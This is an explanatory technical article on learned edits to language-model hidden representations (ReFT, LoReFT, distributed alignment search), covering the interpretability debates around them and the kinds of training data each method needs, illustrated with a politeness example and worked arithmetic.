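# Intervention-based fine-tuning of hidden representations and the data it needs

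## What does it mean to edit a hidden representation, and what data can teach the edit?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training. Developers who want to change this behaviour, for instance to make the model answer customers politely, usually fine-tune it, which means they train it further on examples and so change some or all of the weights. Another family of methods leaves the weights alone and instead changes the vectors that the network produces between input and output. These methods came out of interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers call the vectors hidden representations, or activations, and a change to one an intervention, or edit. A learned edit can be very small, sometimes a single vector of a few thousand numbers.

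Researchers disagree about what data is needed to learn an edit, partly because several papers use the word "paired" to describe different kinds of data. The disagreement matters most for representation fine-tuning (ReFT), a widely used family of learned edits, because recent work describes ReFT as needing pairs of counterfactual inputs. If that is right, nobody can use ReFT properly on tasks where such inputs do not exist.

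### From tokens to an edited vector

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a starting vector, called its embedding. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token from the previous vectors. We write *h*(*p*, *l*) for the vector at position *p* after layer *l*. A model with 32 layers produces 320 of these hidden representations for a ten-token prompt. It computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the last position after the last layer.

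Each layer, or block, has two parts. An attention part moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the incoming vector, which a "skip connection" carries past the computation unchanged. The vector at any point is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can keep different information in different subspaces.

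That persistence makes editing possible. Suppose a program pauses the computation after layer 12, replaces the vector at the last position with another, and resumes. Layers 13 to 32 then process the new vector exactly as if the first twelve layers had produced it, and attention carries the effect to the tokens that follow. The weights are frozen, meaning their values don't change, so turning off the edit restores the original model.

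Two ways to edit a hidden representation are to add a fixed vector to it and to overwrite one of its coordinates. Suppose a three-dimensional representation is (2, −1, 4). Adding (0, 3, 0) gives (2, 2, 4), and the same edit shifts the representation of every other input by the same amount. Setting the second coordinate to 5 gives (2, 5, 4) regardless of that coordinate's previous value, so the edit erases what the input contributed to it.

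The paper that introduced representation fine-tuning, *ReFT* (2024), has a general definition that covers both cases. An intervention consists of

- a function Φ, which takes a vector of *d* numbers to another vector of *d* numbers,
- a set of positions *P*, and
- a layer *l*.

The edit replaces *h*(*p*, *l*) with Φ(*h*(*p*, *l*)) at every position in *P* and leaves the other positions unchanged. Any training adjusts only the parameters inside Φ. For example, an edit meant to make replies polite might add one learned vector (the function) at the last three tokens of the prompt (the positions) after layer 12.

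An edit can go in several places within one block, so "the layer" needs to be specified a little more precisely than the definition suggests. The edit can change the MLP's output before that output joins the residual stream, or it can change the stream afterwards. Descriptions of the same method differ on this. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, describe ReFT as an edit to the MLP output, whereas the *ReFT* paper describes it as an edit to the residual stream.

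### Editing activations and changing weights

Interventions are usually compared with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that changes weights but trains few parameters. For a weight matrix *W* of size *d* × *e*, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *A* of size *d* × *r* and *B* of size *e* × *r*, and replaces *W* with *W* + *AB*ᵀ. If *d* and *e* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that one can add the product into *W* after training so that the model runs at its original speed, but that this is impractical when one server has to switch between many adaptations. LoRA affects every token that passes through the matrix, whereas an intervention applies only at its chosen positions and can act directly on the residual stream,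 which has no weights for LoRA to change.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares changing a model's weights from *W* to *W* + δ*W* with editing a hidden representation from *h* to *h* + δ*h*. For small changes, an edit to the vector entering an MLP shifts the MLP's output by an expression of nearly the same form as a change to its weights. The exception is a change to the MLP's last matrix, which has a counterpart in an edit made after the MLP but not in one made before it. Even so, each approach can express changes that the other cannot. In a simplified block that outputs *x* + *W F*(*x*), where *x* comes through the skip connection and *F*(*x*) is the features inside the MLP, changing *W* reweights the features and leaves *x* untouched. A linear edit to the block's output acts on the whole sum, so it cannot in general treat *x* and *F*(*x*)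 separately.

### The hypothesis behind simple edits

Φ could be any function, but most published edits either add a vector or change the representation only within a small linear subspace. The linear representation hypothesis motivates these simple edits. It holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions (or low-dimensional subspaces) in activation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If politeness were also a direction, moving an activation along it would make the reply more polite without changing its content.

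The idea that models represent features as linear directions is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to pin down. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models represent on a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a feature that turns out not to be linear can always be excluded from the "some". Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at identifying whether a piece was black or white, but 99% at identifying whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The survey concludes that a testable claim has to name the model, the place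 in the network, the feature and the dataset, and state whether the information is merely present or the output depends on it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family". Even where a direction exists, it can drift across layers or languages, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

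Whether politeness is a direction after layer 12 of a particular model is an empirical question. A fixed vector might make replies more polite even if politeness is not a direction there, but then the hypothesis would not explain why.

### Five kinds of training data

Suppose a developer wants a model to reply politely and has chosen a layer, positions and a simple Φ with adjustable parameters. The developer still needs data. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of methods for rewriting text in another style, gives an example in which "You are wrong" becomes "I think you might be mistaken". If a user writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?", the blunt reply is "You are wrong. It is Canberra." The polite reply is "I think you might be mistaken. It is Canberra." Both contain the same correction.

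A counterfactual input pair consists of two inputs that differ in one chosen variable, together with the output expected if only that variable were swapped. Suppose the variable is the requested tone. The base, which is the input whose activation the method edits, is "Answer bluntly: Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" The source, which supplies the new value, is the same text with "politely" in place of "bluntly". The expected output is the polite reply. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which subspace of an activation carries a variable, trains on such pairs. To create one, a person must choose the variable, write two inputs that agree in everything else, and know what the model should output after the swap. The last step is difficult for politeness because a question about capitals has one right answer but many polite wordings, and someone has to pick one.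 Pairs are even harder to create for some other concepts. "King" has an obvious counterpart in "queen", but a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious counterpart, and Lee and colleagues note that definitions built on counterfactual pairs do not extend naturally to a feature like that.

A demonstration is much less demanding. It pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give, in this case the bare question about Sydney with the polite reply. Training raises the probability of that reply, token by token. Someone only has to write or find one good answer per prompt. They don't need a blunt answer or an explanation of what makes the good one polite.

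A contrast pair consists of two matched texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and the method compares the activations they produce. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions. One item is a question about whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. The two texts in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end. In the running example, the question about Sydney would have the polite reply as option A and the blunt one as option B, and one text would end in "(A)" and the other in "(B)". The item's writer must write both options and know which is polite. It would also be wise to vary which letter marks the polite option, because the activations for the two letters always differ and that difference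 would otherwise end up in the edit.

A preference pair is one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. For the question about Sydney, the polite reply is marked as better and the blunt reply as worse. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes this as a triplet of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. Contrast pairs contain the same material, and Panickssery and colleagues also define their dataset as triplets, of a prompt, a positive completion and a negative completion. With contrast pairs one records activations and compares them, while with preference pairs one trains the edit to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For a preference pair, a person must judge which answer is better, and that can be a matter of taste in a way that judging which answer is polite is not.

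In unpaired data, no sentence in one collection is a version of a sentence in the other. The source collection might hold blunt sentences such as "Send me the report by noon," and the target collection polite ones such as "Could you call me when you get back?" Methods that learn a transport map, a function that moves the distribution of source activations onto the distribution of target activations, can work from such data. A person or a classifier only has to sort the texts. Niu and Bansal's *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018) trained older dialogue models and did not edit activations, but it collected polite replies this way, keeping lines of film dialogue that a politeness classifier scored above 0.8. *Politeness Transfer* (2020) did much the same with Enron emails and a threshold of 90%, which left over 270,000 polite sentences. Sorting takes little effort, but the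 collections may differ in more than tone. If the polite sentences come from office email and the blunt ones from film scripts, an edit can learn that difference too.

| Format | What someone must know or supply |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual input pair | The variable to change, two inputs that differ in it alone, and the output expected after the swap |
| Demonstration | One good answer to each prompt |
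| Contrast pair | Two texts alike except for the behaviour, and which of them shows it |
| Preference pair | Two answers to one prompt, and which is better |
| Unpaired sets | Which of two collections each text belongs to |

Discarding part of the data is often enough to convert it from one format to another. Dropping the rejected answer from a preference pair leaves a demonstration, and removing the pairing between the polite and blunt texts in many contrast pairs leaves two unpaired sets. The reverse conversions require new text or new judgements, though a language model can do much of the work. Wu, Yu and colleagues, for example, started from instructions paired with responses that contained a given concept. To obtain preference pairs, they had to generate a second response, without the concept, to each instruction.

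### What "paired" means

The same authors call their starting material "paired training data", meaning instructions paired with responses, and then say that it lacks "paired preference data", meaning pairs of responses. These statements are consistent but easy to mistake for a contradiction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods that steer language models, also write of labelled "pairs of instructions and responses". These are demonstrations, labelled for whether the response contains the concept. The positive and negative examples come from separately sampled instructions and are not matched with one another. Panickssery and colleagues use "paired prompts" to mean contrast pairs. Niu and Bansal use "unpaired" to mean that there is no parallel data, which would match sentences with their rewritings in another style.

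More specific terms do not always help. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) groups the data of several steering methods as contrastive pairs. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) study when models decline to answer. They build matched questions from templates, such as "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" and the same question without "2006", which is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. They call these counterfactual pairs, and the inputs do differ in only one respect. But the pairs come with no expected output, and the method compares average activations, so they are contrast pairs in the terms used above. The same paper also uses "counterfactual pair dataset" for a set of harmful instructions from one source and a set of harmless ones from another, which are unpaired.

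*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on learning edits from unpaired sets, states that ReFT needs paired data, in which each target sample is a counterfactual of a source sample. The chapter says such data matter for tasks like translation but are not available for many others, such as making a model less toxic. Later, however, it describes both ReFT and the method of Panickssery and colleagues as "designed for paired data", although the latter needs only two opposite answers to the same question and no expected output after a swap. The stricter meaning of "paired" would rule ReFT out for most questions of tone, while anyone who can write a blunt and a polite reply can meet the looser one.

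## How do paired counterfactual inputs teach an edit?

Researchers first used counterfactual input pairs to explain networks rather than to adapt them. They tested whether a network that solves a task computes a particular quantity along the way, for example whether a model that adds three numbers first adds two of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests this by learning an edit, and LoReFT, the main form of representation fine-tuning, later used an edit of the same form. Whether LoReFT also needs pairs depends on what the pairs do in DAS.

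### Copying part of one run into another

Suppose a network correctly completes "4+2+8=" with 14, and we hypothesize that it first computes *P* = 4 + 2 and then adds 8. We can write this hypothesis as a small program with inputs *X*, *Y* and *Z*, an intermediate variable *P* = *X* + *Y*, and the output *P* + *Z*. Researchers call such a program a high-level causal model. It specifies how its variables depend on each other, so it also determines what the output would be if *P* had a different value.

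An interchange intervention checks the proposal against the network. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, such as "3+9+7=", and records part of an activation at some layer. The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, such as "4+2+8=", overwrites the same part of that layer's activation with the recorded values, and lets the run finish. In the causal model, the matching operation replaces the base's *P*, 6, with the source's *P*, 12, so the output becomes 12 + 8 = 20. If the copied part of the activation carries *P*, the network should also output 20. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) illustrate the procedure with this pair in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, but they print 11 for 3 + 9 and so get 19.

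The expected answer depends on the two inputs and on the hypothesis about what the copied part carries. If it carried only *X*, the network should output 3 + 2 + 8 = 13. If it carried only *Y*, the output should be 21. If it carried the finished sum, the output should be 19, the same as for the source input alone.

The program is a causal abstraction of the network when intervening on the program's variables always has the same effect as intervening on the matching parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this theory as a common language for interpretability research. Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. There are usually too many possible swaps to try them all, so researchers estimate IIA on randomly sampled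 inputs, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

### Swapping along a direction

The simplest choice for "part of an activation" is a group of neurons, meaning some of the vector's coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), who introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny network for which this choice fails. The network computes "*p* and *q*" from two inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

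*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first input. The causal model now has two true inputs, so the label is "true". Copying neuron *h*₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false".

The two neurons still encode the first input, but only jointly. Projecting any of this network's hidden vectors onto the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives *x*₁. Swapping along this direction changes the base's hidden vector to (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

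A swap of this kind is a distributed interchange intervention (DII). In the form that Pîslar and colleagues use, it reads

DII(*b*, *s*, *R*) = *b* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rb*).

Here *b* and *s* are the activations for the base and source inputs at the same place in the network. The *k* rows of the matrix *R* have length one, are at right angles to one another, and span the subspace to swap. *Rb* and *Rs* are the coordinates of the two activations in that subspace.

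Let *b* = (1, 0), *s* = (3, 2) and *R* = (0.6, 0.8), so that *k* = 1. Then:

- *Rb* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and *Rs* = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4.
- The difference is 2.8, which *R*ᵀ turns back into the vector (1.68, 2.24).
- Adding this to *b* gives (2.68, 2.24).

Along *R*, the new vector has the source's value, 3.4. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), it keeps the base's value, −0.8, and the source's value there, −1.2, has no effect. Both neurons' values changed even though the edit changed the vector along only one direction. If *k* equaled the full dimension, the formula would return *s*, and the smaller *k* is, the more of the base the new vector keeps.

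### Learning which subspace to swap

In these small examples the right direction is known in advance. In a language model it isn't, and DAS finds it by training.

1. The researcher chooses a causal model and one of its variables, then a layer, one or more token positions and the size *k* of the subspace.
2. A program samples a base and a source, runs the causal model on both, swaps the chosen variable and records the resulting output. That output is the counterfactual label.
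3. The network, with its weights frozen, processes both inputs. DII edits the base's activation with the current *R*, and the rest of the network computes a probability for every possible answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the counterfactual label. Gradient descent changes *R* to reduce this loss and keeps its rows orthonormal.
4. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

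Training replaces an exhaustive search that would take impractically long. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32 neurons, and Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 600 million seconds. DAS took 502 seconds. The constraint on *R* lets training choose directions but not stretch the activation along them. In their first version, the researchers trained a full square rotation matrix, but the formula uses only *k* of its rows, and the implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns only those. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional activation, that means learning 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144.

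The label may be longer than one token. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes a procedure for networks that produce sequences, in which the task is frozen at some point, the variable is changed, and the causal model continues from there. In one of Grant's tasks, the network must give one response for each mark it sees. If the base has five marks and the source has three, swapping the count makes the label three responses followed by an end marker.

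### What the source and the causal model supply

The source input supplies *Rs*, the value that DII writes into the base's activation, so DII needs a second input. LoReFT replaces *Rs* with a learned function of the base, so its edit does not transfer a value that the network itself computed.

The causal model supplies the label, which may not appear among the network's ordinary answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model must say whether an amount lies within a price range. The base input asks about $1.50 and the range $2.50 to $7.50, and the source input asks about $9.50 and the range $3.50 to $8.50. The correct answer to both is "No". The intervention takes one variable, whether the amount is above the lower bound, and replaces the base's value (false) with the source's (true). The base's amount was already below its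 upper bound, so both conditions now hold and the label is "Yes". Someone who had only the two inputs and their correct answers would have no reason to train towards "Yes".

As this example shows, the base and source can differ in any number of ways, as long as the causal model determines what the swap should do. The label is easier to get when they differ only in the chosen variable. Swapping that variable should then turn the base's answer into the source's, so the source's answer can serve as the label and there is no need to run a program to compute it. The request for a blunt reply and the otherwise identical request for a polite one are such a pair.

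However, such closely matched pairs can leave it unclear which edit has been learned. Take "4+2+8=" as the base and "4+7+8=" as the source. Swapping *P* = *X* + *Y* should give 11 + 8 = 19, but so would copying the finished sum, so training could produce either edit. The earlier, looser pair distinguishes them because its label is 20 for swapping *P* and 19 for copying the finished sum. Learning an edit that changes only an intermediate variable requires some pairs whose labels differ from the source's answer, and only a causal model can provide those labels. Geiger and colleagues accordingly list two prerequisites for DAS: at least a partial causal graph of how the data arises, and the ability to sample base and source inputs that differ in the values of its variables.

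### The first experiments, in 2023

Geiger and colleagues began with networks small enough to check closely. One three-layer network received four objects, each represented by a random vector, and was trained to output true if the first two and the last two both matched, or if neither pair did. It solved the task perfectly. The causal model had two intermediate variables, one for each comparison, and a program used it to generate 640,000 counterfactual examples. At the first layer, with 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. By the third layer, IIA had fallen to 0.50, which is chance level. An alternative causal model, in which the network only stores the first object until the end, reached at most 0.55 at any layer.

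The second network was BERT, an early language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and about half the examples contained a negation that reversed the answer. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, with one subspace for the negation and another for the relation between the two words. But a second round of DAS inside the latter subspace split it almost completely into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so it stored the two words rather than their relation. The same test on the equality network reached an IIA of only 0.51, so that network did seem to compute an abstract "same or different". These figures are the best of three runs on the training pairs, though the researchers also tracked IIA on held-out pairs.

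Later in 2023 Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, then a typical open instruction-following model, with 7 billion parameters. They used the price-range task, which Alpaca got right 85% of the time. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns the size of the subspace. Each rotated dimension has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy, and training gradually pushes these weights towards 0 or 1. Each run used 20,000 counterfactual examples and took about an hour and a half on one A100 processor. The team compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

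| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That variable, and whether the amount is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca thus seems to check the bounds one by one. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the activation's dimensions. The subspaces also worked when the task changed. A subspace learned on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51, which was not in the training data. IIA was still 0.83 when an irrelevant sentence came before the prompt, or when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A low score would have been harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the network might store the variable in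 a non-linear form that a rotation cannot isolate, or follow an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

### When no single causal model fits

An IIA of 0.70 is also ambiguous. The causal model may be roughly right for all inputs, or exactly right for some and wrong for others. Pîslar and colleagues studied this with the 12-layer GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to add three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10. They could find the three numbers as separate variables up to layer 4, but only the finished sum at layer 11. Every partial sum had an intermediate score in the layers between. *X* + *Y* scored highest, probably because the model reads from left to right and has seen *X* but not *Z* when it reaches *Y*.

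They concluded that the network is in different states of the computation for different inputs, so they built combined causal models. A combined model assigns each input to whichever simple model fits it. Inputs that none of them fits go to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network produces the right answer. Requiring a higher IIA reduces the number of inputs a non-trivial model can cover. In a second task, with 64 Boolean expressions, one combination covered 88% of the inputs at an IIA of 1.00, whereas its component models each covered less than half. At a required IIA of 0.80, the combination had no advantage because the simple models already covered all the inputs.

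Both tasks are toys, and the researchers reused the subspaces they had learned for the simple models instead of training new ones on the sorted inputs. Still, the result makes counterfactual labels harder to construct, because the causal model has to solve the task in the same way as the network. If the network's method varies from input to input, a single causal model will give some pairs a label that the network cannot produce.

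### The price of a pair

Counterfactual data takes little effort to produce when a program can generate the labels. Each of *n* inputs can serve as the base for each of the others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. The 1,000 possible sums in the addition task yield 999,000 pairs, and Pîslar and colleagues trained on 256,000 examples. Some pairs train the edit to leave the base's answer unchanged. For example, "4+2" and "1+5" have the same *P*, so the label is the base's own answer.

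Short templates extend this to simple language. For the BERT experiment, the researchers inserted new words into sentences with a gap, such as "a man is talking to someone in a …". They had to use only pairs in which one word was a more general term for the other, because whether "car" implies "tree" has no sensible answer.

A thousand free-text inputs, such as customer emails, also form 999,000 ordered pairs, but no program can determine how the reply to one email should read if only its tone came from another. A person would have to write that reply, or write a matched version of each email and accept the weaker evidence that matched pairs provide. Someone would also need a causal model of how tone affects a reply. Even for well-defined tasks, this is the least mechanical step, because researchers propose a few candidate algorithms by hand from what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*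 calls a "vast space".

The network must also be able to do the task already, because the method looks for a value that the network computes and uses. This ruled out a good deal in 2023. Wu and colleagues tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several open models and mostly struggled to find multi-step problems that these models could solve. Current models remove much of that obstacle, but they don't write the causal model for an open-ended task. (A developer who wants to teach a network something new has a different problem, and DAS was never meant for it.)

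### Subspaces that the network does not use

Because a trained search finds whatever satisfies its objective, critics have asked whether a high score shows that the network uses the subspace found. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a case where the score is high but the network does not use the subspace. The network copies its input *x* to the output through three hidden units, whose values are (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed.

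Now suppose we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, with *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and DII gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, which is what a successful swap should produce. But the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output, still holds the base's value. The swap took its information from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and used it to activate the second, which is normally zero.

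The researchers then reported the same effect in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and break off just as one of them gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the right completion is "Mary". The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, and measured how much a swap along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that no preference remained.

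Makelov and colleagues found that copying the whole activation inside the MLP of layer 8 had a small effect opposite to the intended one (−8%), as one would expect if that MLP plays no part in the task. Copying a single direction of the activation had an effect of 46.7%, which fell to 13.5% when they removed the component of this direction that cannot influence the MLP's output. In the residual stream, the learned direction had an effect of 140.7%, and 127.5% remained after the corresponding test. The results differ because the MLP compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768. At least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on its output, which leaves many inactive directions for a search to use. The researchers conclude that swaps in the residual stream, where ReFT makes its edits, are less prone to the illusion, and they do not reject the method itself.

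In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations also satisfy it. They attribute the cases observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first objection is stronger against the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues grant that rotating its hidden layer would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so which direction counts as illusory there is partly a matter of convention. The objection is weaker against the GPT-2 result, because no rotation within the MLP would explain why one direction of an activation does what the whole activation does not. The two sides disagree about the cause of that result, and the GPT-2 figures alone do not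 settle the question.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A swap that works through a silent pathway still changes the output, so it may satisfy a developer who only wants different behaviour, even though it can push activations into regions that ordinary inputs never reach. But it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know which variable the network uses.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, extend the objection to searches that can use any reversible function instead of a rotation. The function transforms the activation, the swap is made in the transformed coordinates, and the inverse function turns the result back into an activation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some function of this kind aligns the two. The proof relies mainly on two of these assumptions.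 The first is that every activation still determines the input that produced it, so the function can compute any variable from it. The second is that, at every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation, so there is always a vector that yields the required label.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that training can find such functions. On the same kind of sentence-completion task, a sufficiently complex function reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues accept that restricting the search to linear maps avoids their theorem. But every conclusion then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly.

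Geiger and colleagues found that DAS, a linear search, could also raise IIA on a random network once its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its 16-dimensional input. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised model of Alpaca's size and got up to 69%, about what always giving the most frequent answer would score (66%).

Testing on new inputs reveals most of these spurious alignments. The 69% fell to zero when Wu and colleagues changed the price range or the wording, while Alpaca's own subspaces still worked. Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, and their non-linear functions also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Held-out pairs from the same generator are therefore too weak a test, because they share its names, number ranges and phrasing. A program can easily vary all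 of these, but with handwritten pairs, someone has to write a second set that deliberately differs from the first.

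## How does representation fine-tuning work, and does it need counterfactual pairs?

DAS runs the network on a source input and writes a value from that run into the base input's activation, because a researcher who wants to know what the network computes needs a value that the network produced. A developer who wants polite replies can use any value that leads to them, so LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT) learns the value during training.

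### Replacing the source with a learned value

The swap formula in the previous section was DII(*b*, *s*, *R*) = *b* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rb*). To get LoReFT, write *h* for the activation that the edit changes, and replace *Rs* with *Wh* + *b*:

Φ(*h*) = *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*).

The letter *b* now stands for a learned constant instead of the base. If the activation has *d* numbers and the subspace has *r* dimensions, then *R* and *W* each have *r* rows of *d* numbers, and *b* has *r* numbers. The rank of the edit is *r*. Training adjusts *R*, *W* and *b* while keeping the rows of *R* at length one and at right angles to one another, as in DAS.

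In the earlier example, the activation is *h* = (1, 0) and the direction is *R* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose training gives *W* = (0.5, 0) and *b* = 1.

- The new value is *Wh* + *b* = 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 = 1.5.
- The current value is *Rh* = 0.6.
- The difference is 0.9, which *R*ᵀ turns into the vector (0.54, 0.72).
- Adding this to *h* gives (1.54, 0.72).

The result has the value 1.5 along *R* and keeps the old value, −0.8, along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). The swap in the earlier example did the same thing with the value 3.4, but it took that value from the source activation (3, 2), while this edit used no second input.

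The new value depends on the input, because *W* multiplies *h*. If (3, 2) is itself the activation to edit, the new value is 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5 and the current one is 3.4, so the edit moves the activation by −0.9 along *R*, to (2.46, 1.28). The same edit therefore moves one activation forwards along *R* and another backwards, which a fixed steering vector can't do.

The *ReFT* paper calls *Wh* + *b* a "learned projected source", and the name is mathematically fair. In the first example, a swap from the vector (0.9, 1.2) would also give (1.54, 0.72), because that vector has the value 1.5 along *R*. But there need not be any text that makes the model produce this vector.

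### Which parts of the formula matter

The paper also defines a cheaper variant, DiReFT, without the subtraction of *Rh* and without the constraint on *R*:

Φ(*h*) = *h* + *W*₂ᵀ(*W*₁*h* + *b*).

This looks like LoRA applied to an activation instead of a weight matrix.

At the same rank, LoReFT and DiReFT can express exactly the same edits. *Wh* − *Rh* equals (*W* − *R*)*h*, and since training can choose any *W*, *W* − *R* can be any matrix of the same shape. The constraint on *R* doesn't limit the edits either, because any *W*₂ᵀ is the product of a matrix with orthonormal columns and a small *r* × *r* matrix, and *W*₁ and *b* can be multiplied by the small matrix in advance. The two forms differ only in how training moves through the possible edits and how much computation each step takes.

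The ReFT paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which matter. The team trained six versions of the edit on arithmetic word problems, using two sizes of LLaMA, an open language model from 2023. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

| Edit | What it does | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* + *R*ᵀ*b* | Adds a fixed vector | 31.3 | 39.5 |
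| *h* + *R*ᵀ(*b* − *Rh*) | Overwrites the subspace with a fixed value | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b*) | Adds a vector that depends on the input | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| *h* + *W*₂ᵀ(*W*₁*h* + *b* − *W*₂*h*) | LoReFT without the constraint | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| *h* + *W*₂ᵀ(*W*₁*h* + *b*) | DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*) | LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The scores of the four input-dependent edits are within about two points of one another. Removing *W* from LoReFT lowers the score by 5.5 points on the smaller model and 2.2 on the larger, although it also halves the number of trained parameters. The subtraction, which comes from DAS, helps considerably when the edit is constant but hardly at all when it depends on the input. So much of LoReFT's accuracy on these problems comes from *W*, which has no counterpart in DAS.

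### Training on prompts and answers

LoReFT trains on demonstrations, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does. In the running example, the prompt *x* is "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" and the target answer *y* is "I think you might be mistaken. It is Canberra."

1. The frozen model processes the prompt, and LoReFT edits the activations at the chosen layers and positions.
2. For each token of the target answer, the model computes the probability of that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the target. It receives these earlier tokens even if it would have written something else, a practice known as teacher forcing.
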